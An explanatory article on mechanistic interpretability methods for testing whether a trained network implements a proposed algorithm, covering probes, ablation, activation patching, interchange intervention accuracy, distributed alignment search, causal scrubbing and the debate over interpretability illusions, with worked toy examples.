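# Testing whether a trained neural network implements a proposed theory

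## What it means for a network to implement a theory

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. Engineers choose the shape of the chain, and a training procedure then sets the numbers inside it, adjusting them little by little until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down how the finished network gets its answers, and a large network has billions of these internal numbers, far too many for anyone to find the method by inspecting them.

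Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its outputs. They propose theories, for instance that a network adds numbers using trigonometry. The first evidence for such a theory is usually that it gives the same outputs as the network, or that researchers find one of its quantities among the network's internal numbers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two theories that contradict each other about the inside of a network may fit it equally well. A network implements a theory only if its internal causes and effects match the theory's steps, and researchers disagree about how strict the match must be.

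### A task and a network to check by hand

The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the hierarchical equality task in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. The answer is yes for two circles beside two stars, and also for a circle and a star beside a square and a triangle. The answer is no for two circles beside a star and a square. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at the task, while pigeons and most other primates have not. Some psychologists took success as a sign of symbolic thought, which they believed neural networks were incapable of.

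The obvious algorithm, M, computes two intermediate quantities. B1 is 1 if the items in the first pair match and 0 if they differ, and B2 is defined the same way for the second pair. M outputs yes if B1 equals B2.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also set the numbers of a small network by hand so that it solves the task. Each object is a 0 or a 1, which makes four inputs, x1 to x4, and 16 possible cases. The network has layers, which are rows of units (or neurons). Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. The number that a unit puts out on a given input is its activation, and the activations of a layer together form a vector. Weights stay the same from one input to the next; activations change. Written out, the network is:

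- First hidden layer: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- Second hidden layer: g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- Output: y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. The sum h1 + h2 is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it is the same, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. So g1 + g2 is 1 exactly when one pair differs and the other does not, which is enough to determine the answer. The two 0.99 terms only shrink the margin, but they must be subtracted, as in the general formula that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives for a network of this type. If they were added, the output would be above 0 when both pairs differ, which would incorrectly mean no.

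### Matching the outputs

A rival algorithm, M*, has two variables. D1 records whether the first pair is the same, just as B1 does. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2, so nothing in M* depends on D1. An idle variable like D1 is plausible in a real network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use.

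| First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | Answer of M | Answer of M* | Network output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| same | same | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 (yes) |
| differs | same | 0 | 1 | no | no | 0.01 (no) |
| same | differs | 1 | 0 | no | no | 0.01 (no) |
| differs | differs | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | 0 (yes) |

Each row covers four of the 16 possible inputs. M, M* and the network agree on all 16, so the network's behaviour gives no basis for choosing between M and M*.

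For larger networks, a complete record is impossible to collect, and the data may never include the inputs that would separate two theories. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures of the same sort, which fits both the theory that they use the digits' shapes and the theory that they use the hue. When the researchers edited single digits so that shape and hue no longer matched, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, as often as hue-based labels do. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that when the data never contain the cases that separate the theories, no method that learns from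 observation alone can guarantee the right predictions for edits, however much data it has.

### Finding a quantity with a probe

Researchers can look inside a network by training a probe, a small model (often just a weighted sum) that predicts some quantity from the network's activations. In the hand-set network, a probe for "the first pair is the same" would score 100%, since 1 − h1 − h2 gives the answer on every input. This rules out theories in which the network never represents the first pair separately. It doesn't distinguish M from M*, because both contain a variable with exactly those values. They differ over whether that variable has any effect, which a probe doesn't test.

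Trained networks also show a gap between what a probe can find and what the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a grid of patches, to count black shapes on a blank background, which it learned to do without error. In the final layers, probes on the activations at a patch containing a shape recovered the count for the whole image with over 90% accuracy. Yet copying those activations from an image with two shapes into the network's run on an image with one left the answer at 1. In the middle layers, the same copying changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes there recovered the count poorly. Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of images, but all with a single network on a synthetic task, so the result shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often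 they do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found similar evidence by splitting a model's activations into many features and comparing those a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features in both groups flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

Probe scores also need a baseline, because a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. The untrained baseline is a test's score on a network with random weights. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for interpretability tools, probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model and 84% on a randomly initialised one, so training accounts for ten of the 94 points. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found the same problem with scores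 for how interpretable a model's features are, which were often similar for trained and random models. They recommend using random baselines routinely.

### Changing the activations

M and M* differ in what would happen if the first-pair variable had a different value while everything else stayed the same. To make this precise, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe both algorithms and networks as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. M is a causal model with seven variables (four inputs, B1, B2 and the answer), and the hand-set network is one with thirteen. An intervention overrides a mechanism, most simply by holding a variable at a fixed value regardless of its usual causes. Everything downstream is then computed as normal.

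Ablation is the crudest intervention on a network. The researcher removes a part, or replaces its activations with some neutral value, and sees what changes. Setting h1 and h2 to 0 makes the network give the wrong answer on all eight inputs whose first pair differs, so its answers depend on those two units. This already counts against M* if its idle variable is located there. But which inputs fail depends on the replacement value. If the researcher instead uses the units' average activations, 0.25 each, the network gives the wrong answer on the other eight inputs. This is because the network represents "same" by setting both units to 0, while no input ever produces the pair (0.25, 0.25), which the later layers treat as "different".

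Researchers use ablation mainly to test circuits, the parts of a network that are said to carry out a given behaviour. A circuit is necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is overwritten. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Even a circuit that met all three criteria would only show where the computation happens, while a theory must also correctly describe what each part contributes.

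An interchange intervention, or activation patching, avoids arbitrary replacement values by taking the new value from another run of the same network. The network processes a base input, and the replacement value comes from its run on a source input.

1. The base input is (1, 1, 1, 1). Both pairs are the same, every hidden activation is 0, and the output is 0: yes.
2. The source input is (1, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is again 0: yes.
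3. On the base input, replace h1 and h2 with their source values, 1 and 0. The first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second becomes (1, 0, 1, 0).
4. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01: no.

The patch produces a no, although each of the two inputs produces a yes on its own. M predicts this because its B1 goes from 1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1, so the two no longer match and the answer flips. M* predicts no change, since D1 has no effect and D2 still holds the answer for the base input. The patch therefore distinguishes M from M*, which all 16 inputs could not do.

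### Scoring a theory, and where to put its variables

A single patch could be a fluke in a less tidy network, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over every ordered pair of inputs. With n inputs, for one variable of the algorithm,

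IIA = (number of base–source pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm agree) / n²

The hand-set network has 16² = 256 base-source pairs. With the first-pair variable placed in h1 and h2, M is right on all 256. M* is right on the 128 where base and source agree about the first pair, because there the patch doesn't change the output. A theory can therefore score 50% here by predicting that patches never change the output. An IIA in the middle of the range means little unless we know what a theory with an idle variable would have scored on the same pairs.

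A network can also have an IIA below 100% even when all its outputs are correct. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden units. The network computes AND, answering "true" only when both inputs are true, and the proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable before combining them. All four outputs are correct, but the weights mix the inputs slightly, so the first hidden unit is 0.5 when both inputs are true and 0.45 when only the first is. The network outputs "true" only when the hidden units add up to more than 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55, so the output is "true". Patching in the first unit's value from the input (true, false) makes the sum 0.45 + 0.55, which is exactly 1, so the output changes to "false". The algorithm predicts no change, because the first input is true in both runs. Six of the 32 possible patches fail in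 this way, giving an IIA of 81.25%.

An IIA score applies to a theory together with a placement, the choice of which units hold which variable. The hand-set network contains a decoy, the unit g3, which is also 1 exactly when the first pair differs. A probe would therefore support placing the first-pair variable there as strongly as in h1 and h2. With the variable placed in g3, M is right on only 160 of the 256 patches (62.5%), and M* is right on 224 (87.5%). Somebody who tested only g3 would conclude that the first-pair variable has almost no effect on the output, and would prefer M*. That conclusion is wrong about the network, although g3 itself does have little effect. The mistake shows up only in the remaining 32 patches. In one of them, the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0), where the answer is no, and raising g3 from 0 to 1 changes the answer to yes. A person can try the placements by hand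 in a network this small, but for trained networks researchers use search methods, such as the one in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

### Causal abstraction

The relation that a perfect IIA is meant to detect is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. In the strict version, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of units, the groups do not overlap, and leftover units belong to no group. A map, τ, translates the activations of the groups into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map, ω, translates interventions. For every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm,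 the following must hold:

τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. One definition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also requires that τ map at least one state of the network to each state of the algorithm.

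M meets this standard in the hand-set network. B1 corresponds to h1 and h2, and B2 to h3 and h4. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in M and is left out. The comparison covers only the states of these groups that some input produces, so the averaged pair (0.25, 0.25) does not count against M. This restriction is sensible because the theory concerns how the network handles inputs, but a perfect score therefore guarantees nothing about other states.

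Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used a computer to exhaustively check a larger hand-set network for the same task. With three shapes in place of 0 and 1, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 base–source pairs for a patch on either intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations when each of the two variables gets its own source. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. A language model has too many possible inputs to check this way, so in practice researchers estimate IIA from a sample, and the estimate can miss disagreements in cases the sample leaves out.

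More than one theory can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses a term from statistics and calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that is valid under fixed standards of validity. The explanation of the hand-set network is not identifiable under the standard "gives the right output on all 16 inputs", since M and M* both qualify. Adding "and has an IIA of 100% with the first-pair variable in h1 and h2" rules out M*, but not every other alternative to M. For example, an algorithm that records whether each pair *differs*, and then compares the two records, passes every patch that M passes. Most people would call that M with its labels reversed. Cases are harder when two surviving explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, or describe different algorithms.

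How many survive depends heavily on how loosely τ is constrained. Constructive abstraction requires the researcher to group the units as they are. A looser definition, which Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept, lets the researcher first re-express the system's states with an invertible function. If any such function is allowed, M* counts as an implementation of M.

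## Searching for an algorithm with interventions: pairs and prices

Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, allows rotations of a network's units. This is more flexible than taking the units exactly as they are, but more restrictive than allowing any invertible function. It is what *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls a "what-then-where" method, because the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network.

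Another small network that computes AND shows why a rotation may be necessary. Its hidden activations are the two inputs, each 0 or 1, turned through 20 degrees:

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where anything above 0 means "true"

All four answers are correct, but each hidden unit mixes the inputs, so patches can again fail if the theory places the first input in h1 and the second in h2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, patching h1 raises it from −0.34 to 0.60. The output is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false", where the algorithm predicts "true". But turning the hidden pair back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to x1 and x2. If we patch the first of these and then undo the turn, the hidden pair becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the output 0.08, or "true". All the other patches on these coordinates succeed too, so the algorithm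 was right and only the placement of its variables was wrong.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so a training procedure has to find it.

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and picks a layer of the trained network. The network's weights stay fixed from here on.
2. A matrix R rotates the layer's activation vector. Each new coordinate is a mixture of the old activations, no information disappears, and the inverse matrix R⁻¹ undoes the rotation.
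3. Each variable gets its own set of rotated coordinates, for instance the first eight for B1 and the next eight for B2. Any others belong to no variable.
4. For an interchange intervention, the researcher rotates the activation vectors of the base and the source, overwrites one variable's coordinates in the base with those of the source, rotates back and lets the network finish.
5. The algorithm's output under the matching intervention serves as the target. Gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that also trains networks, changes R to bring the patched network's output closer to that target.
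6. After many such pairs the researcher freezes R and computes the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

If P keeps the coordinates of the patched variable and sets the others to 0, the fourth step is:

patched activations = R⁻¹ (R·h_base − P·R·h_base + P·R·h_source)

The researchers tried this on a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality, with objects represented by random vectors. The network made no errors, even on vectors that were not in its training data. They compared three theories about the network's intermediate variables: that it computes whether each pair matches, that it computes this for the first pair only, and that it stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the last step. The table gives the IIA for layers of 16 units with eight rotated coordinates per variable, next to the best result of a search over groups of unrotated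 units.

| Variables in the theory | Placement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities | rotated coordinates | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equalities | groups of units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| First equality only | rotated coordinates | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First equality only | groups of units | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Identity of first object | rotated coordinates | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
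| Identity of first object | groups of units | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In the first layer, the theory with both equalities correctly predicts the result of every patch. In the later layers, all the scores are much closer to 0.5, presumably because the network has already merged the two relations into an answer. The theory with only the first equality is compatible with the theory with both, since a network that uses both relations also uses the first. It scored 0.99 in a network with 32 units per layer.

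These scores come from the same pairs that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. The published table doesn't use the 19,200 pairs set aside for testing. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain the perfect score, because a 16-by-16 matrix has little capacity to memorise 640,000 training pairs.

Individual units were not enough because the network spreads each relation over many of them. Even the whole-unit assignment closest to the best rotation reached only 0.73. However, the search over groups tried only windows of neighbouring units, out of about 600 million ways to choose 16 of the 32 units. The experiment shows that rotation found a solution that a practical search over units missed, but it doesn't rule out that some untried group would have done better.

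Even with a perfect IIA, the coordinates could hold either the relation between the two objects or the objects themselves, from which a later layer would work out the relation. To test this, the researchers trained a second rotation, inside the coordinates for the first equality, to find the first object's identity. That rotation scored 0.51, so the network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects.

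The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Distributed alignment search found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. A second rotation split that variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. At that point in BERT, the model was storing the two words rather than the relation between them, which the perfect score had not revealed.

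### Four algorithms for checking a price

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from small networks to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca is now outdated, but the experiment is a good example of what comparing algorithms can establish. The researchers asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers kept the gap between the two amounts within 2.50 to 7.50 dollars, because the model made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger.

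For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of Alpaca has 4,096 activations, so R has 16.8 million entries. Trying every number of coordinates per variable would take too long, so the researchers optimized that number during training. At first each coordinate is partly patched. The boundary between patched and unpatched coordinates then sharpens until every coordinate is either fully patched or not patched at all. Where the search succeeded, a variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

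All four candidate algorithms solve the task perfectly. The last column gives the approximate score with a random rotation. This score varies from row to row because patching some variables changes the right answer less often.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
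| Mid-point distance | the mid-point between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two bounds as one unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms scored about as high as Alpaca's accuracy allows. A score of 0.90 can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 because a patch can occasionally correct an error. The mid-point and bracket algorithms scored only 10–12 points higher than a random rotation.

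The boundary result also held in new conditions. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 dollars and applied it unchanged to the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 with the original bounds and 0.95 with the new ones. It was 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A rotation that was overfitted to its training prompts would fail in new conditions, as the rotations they fitted to an untrained network did. The IIA of those rotations fell from as much as 0.69 to 0.

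The comparison rules out less than the four scores suggest. The researchers searched only seven of the 32 layers, at tokens from the first digit of the price onwards. The two bounds come earlier in the prompt, and Alpaca must represent them there in some form. The low score for bracket identity is therefore evidence that Alpaca doesn't carry the bracket forward as a unit, but it doesn't measure what happens at the earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues note that their method could miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way, and that it can only test algorithms that someone has already thought of.

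Even the successful variable has more than one interpretation. The network might store the difference between the price and the lower bound instead of a yes-or-no value for that bound, and a later step might use only whether the difference is positive. Both theories predict the same output for every patch, so a high IIA for the left-boundary algorithm can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them would take something like the second rotation in BERT.

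Later work has applied the same method to different questions. Huang, Tao and colleagues reused the price task with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They chose distributed alignment search because it had the highest accuracy on benchmarks for locating variables, including MIB, a 2025 benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. Other researchers have tried to automate proposing an algorithm, which Wu and colleagues did by hand.

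### Causal scrubbing

When researchers patch one variable, the other coordinates keep their values from the base input. The left-boundary algorithm could therefore score 0.90 without describing how Alpaca checks the upper bound, because whatever part of the network checks it was left unpatched. Redwood Research's 2022 method, *Causal Scrubbing*, also tests the claim that the rest of the network doesn't matter.

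The researcher states which parts of the network correspond to which steps of the theory. A program then starts at the output and works backwards, replacing every activation that could change, according to the theory, without affecting the behaviour:

- For a part that represents a variable, it takes activations from another input on which that variable has the same value.
- For a part that the theory calls irrelevant, it takes activations from an input picked at random.

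The program does this throughout the network in a single run, so the final output may depend on many different inputs. The theory passes if, on average, the network performs as well as it did before. In one of Redwood Research's examples, part A of a network supposedly checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, and part C is supposedly irrelevant. While the network processes (5, 6, 7), the program may take A's activations from (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3. It may take C's activations from any input.

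The hand-set network for hierarchical equality shows how this separates M from M*. Under M, the program may exchange the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) of h1 and h2, because both mean that the first pair differs. The network still answers correctly on all 16 inputs. If M* places its idle variable in h1 and h2, the program may fill them with values from a random input. Half of the time, the first pair is equal in one of the two inputs and different in the other, so the answer flips. M* therefore fails, with an accuracy of 50%.

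Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activations with its activations on random inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because the claim being tested is that the part carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it. Activations from random inputs stay within the part's usual range of values and lose only their connection to the current input.

Causal scrubbing also misses some false theories, because it only makes replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged. If someone reversed yes and no in the last step of M, the resulting false theory would allow the same replacements and pass, although its IIA would be 0%. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method only tests whether a theory groups inputs correctly, which is not enough to rule out every incorrect hypothesis. A vague theory that treats everything as important is unlikely to fail,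 because it permits few replacements. Averaging can also hide errors, because gains on some inputs may cancel losses on others. The method doesn't search for where a theory's variables belong in the network, so a correct theory fails if they are put in the wrong place.

Geiger (2025) describes both procedures in terms of causal abstraction. They use different interventions, but both test a theory by the network's final output, so neither would reveal that a "relation" in BERT was really two stored words.

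### The dispute over dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search trains its rotation to make patches succeed, and a patch can succeed in more than one way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it may do so through a pathway that the network never normally uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output by way of three hidden units:

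- h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
- output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The third unit alone determines the output. The output does not depend on h1, and h2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. We take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source.

1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1), with output 1. The source activations are (5, 0, 5), with output 5.
2. Instead of patching h3, patch along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which lies halfway between h1 and h2. The base has the coordinate 1/√2 along v, and the source has 5/√2.
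3. To give the base the source's coordinate, add (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

This is the output that patching h3 would give, even though h3 still has its old value. The patch picks up the difference between the two inputs from h1 and changes the output through h2. Patching h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 1. A search based only on outputs therefore provides no grounds for choosing h3 over v.

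Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The correct completion is the name that appears only once. Other researchers had already found that some parts of GPT-2 signal whether that name came first or second, and that later parts use this signal to pick the name.

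Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and another in an MLP layer, a block of 3,072 units. The earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP layer. The layer compresses its 3,072 activations into 768 numbers before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on anything later.

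| Patched part | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its ignored component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its ignored component | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A figure above 100% in the middle column means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name, which was the aim of the patch. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without the component that later parts of the model ignore, just as v would do nothing without h1. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and the residual stream direction was a faithful representation. They even found a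 direction with a stronger effect in the MLP layer after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the MLP result is too weak to mislead anybody. The patch flipped 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything, compared with an IIA of around 85% in Alpaca. They also distrust the other measure, because a fall in the model's probability for the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as removing half of its preference. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three such shifts together would change the answer.

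The reply also argues that removing the component that doesn't affect the output is a bad test, since h3 itself would fail it. In the toy network, the direction of h3 splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the second component alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, but they leave that component at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1, and with that length the output is 5 again. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here the illusion vanishes, for v as well as for h3. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction affects it, and the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs and doesn't have this defect.

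The underlying disagreement is about whether a network's parts should constrain an explanation. Wu and colleagues compare the toy network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways, and they see no illusion in describing it either way. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in the toy network, where a suitable rotation of the hidden layer gives v the role of h3. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's units with the residual stream, which is a separate component.

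On GPT-2, the two sides' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, and they too concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The −8% is the best evidence that the direction found in that layer is an illusion. If the layer normally passed on the signal, replacing the whole layer should have shifted the answer as intended, unless the layer carried two signals that cancel exactly, which Makelov and colleagues consider implausible. The Alpaca result is less vulnerable to this problem, because Wu and colleagues searched complete token representations there, not the inside of an MLP layer.

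Makelov and colleagues also reported illusory directions for facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The reply's argument is stronger here, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on that same pair. The only algorithm tested was therefore "give the source's answer". Such a direction might not work for any other fact, and testing it on held-out facts would have shown whether it did.

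### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

If a search has found variables that a model really uses, they should still be informative when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues tested this by using the variables to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They located the variables on familiar prompts, then altered the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign in the price task with a lira sign. The model's accuracy on that task dropped from 96% to 91%.

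Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the located variable from the model's run on the new prompt into its runs on several familiar prompts that it got right. If the patched runs give the answers that the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts a correct answer on the new prompt. The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the last token of the prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

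| Method, on the price task | Familiar prompts | New currency format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was best on familiar prompts and close to useless on the new ones. Over five tasks with two alterations each, counterfactual simulation scored highest in eight of the ten settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On the task with two names, it scored 0.997 when the names were from another language, against 0.767 for confidence. Its advantage was small where researchers know little about the mechanism. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, the only algorithm available described the multiple-choice format, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 with a distracting text added, against 0.770 for confidence. On an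 instruction-following task with longer prompts, confidence scored higher, 0.931 to 0.860.

These results make it unlikely that the located variables were by-products of fitting a rotation to particular prompts. They don't show how rival algorithms compare, because Huang and colleagues used one algorithm per task, taken from earlier work. Access to activations also doesn't help with every kind of prediction. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. However, these agents were explaining unexpected behaviour, whereas Huang and colleagues started with a known task and a ready-made algorithm.

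Huang and colleagues also compared the IIA of different placements with how well each predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Placements with a higher IIA generally predicted this better, but once the IIA was close to 100%, further increases didn't improve the predictions. Some placements in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those quantities easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two placements of a variable have a similar IIA, they suggest preferring the one that better predicts the model's errors.

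## Counting every explanation of an XOR network

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms on Alpaca, so we don't know how many others would have scored just as well. In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can find out by testing every candidate. A group at the Université Grenoble Alpes did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Most of the networks they studied compute a single logical function such as XOR, which takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs true if exactly one of them is true.

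XOR has more than one formula. "One but not both" is (A or B) and not (A and B). "Only A or only B" is (A and not B) or (B and not A).

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give the correct output on all four inputs, but they use different intermediate steps. The intermediate values in "one but not both" are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas those in "only A or only B" differ and so preserve which input was on. An interchange intervention can detect this difference. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, copying "A or B" or "not (A and B)" from the source run into the base run changes nothing, because both are 1 in both runs. Copying "A and not B" replaces a 1 with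 a 0, and the output changes from 1 to 0.

The Grenoble researchers call two explanations incompatible if they attribute the same behaviour to different algorithms, or to the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Two ways to search

In a circuit-first search, the researchers listed the network's circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no errors. They then interpreted each of these perfect circuits layer by layer. A neuron counts as a logic gate, such as "A or B", if some threshold on its activation separates the cases where the gate outputs yes from those where it outputs no.

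An algorithm-first search starts with formulas. The researchers tried placing a formula's intermediate steps in every possible group of neurons and accepted a placement, or mapping, if its IIA was 100%. They left out mappings contained in a larger one and called the rest minimal.

In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas, picked by hand, and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

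As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

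By contrast, the number of explanations fell as the researchers went from training a network on one function to training it on four at once, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each function. Beyond four, the changes were not statistically significant.

Imperfect training explains little of this. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of accepted algorithms only modestly, and adding noise to the inputs had no significant effect on the algorithm-first results. The researchers also found several explanations for untrained random networks that happened to compute a logical function.

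### How many of them really differ

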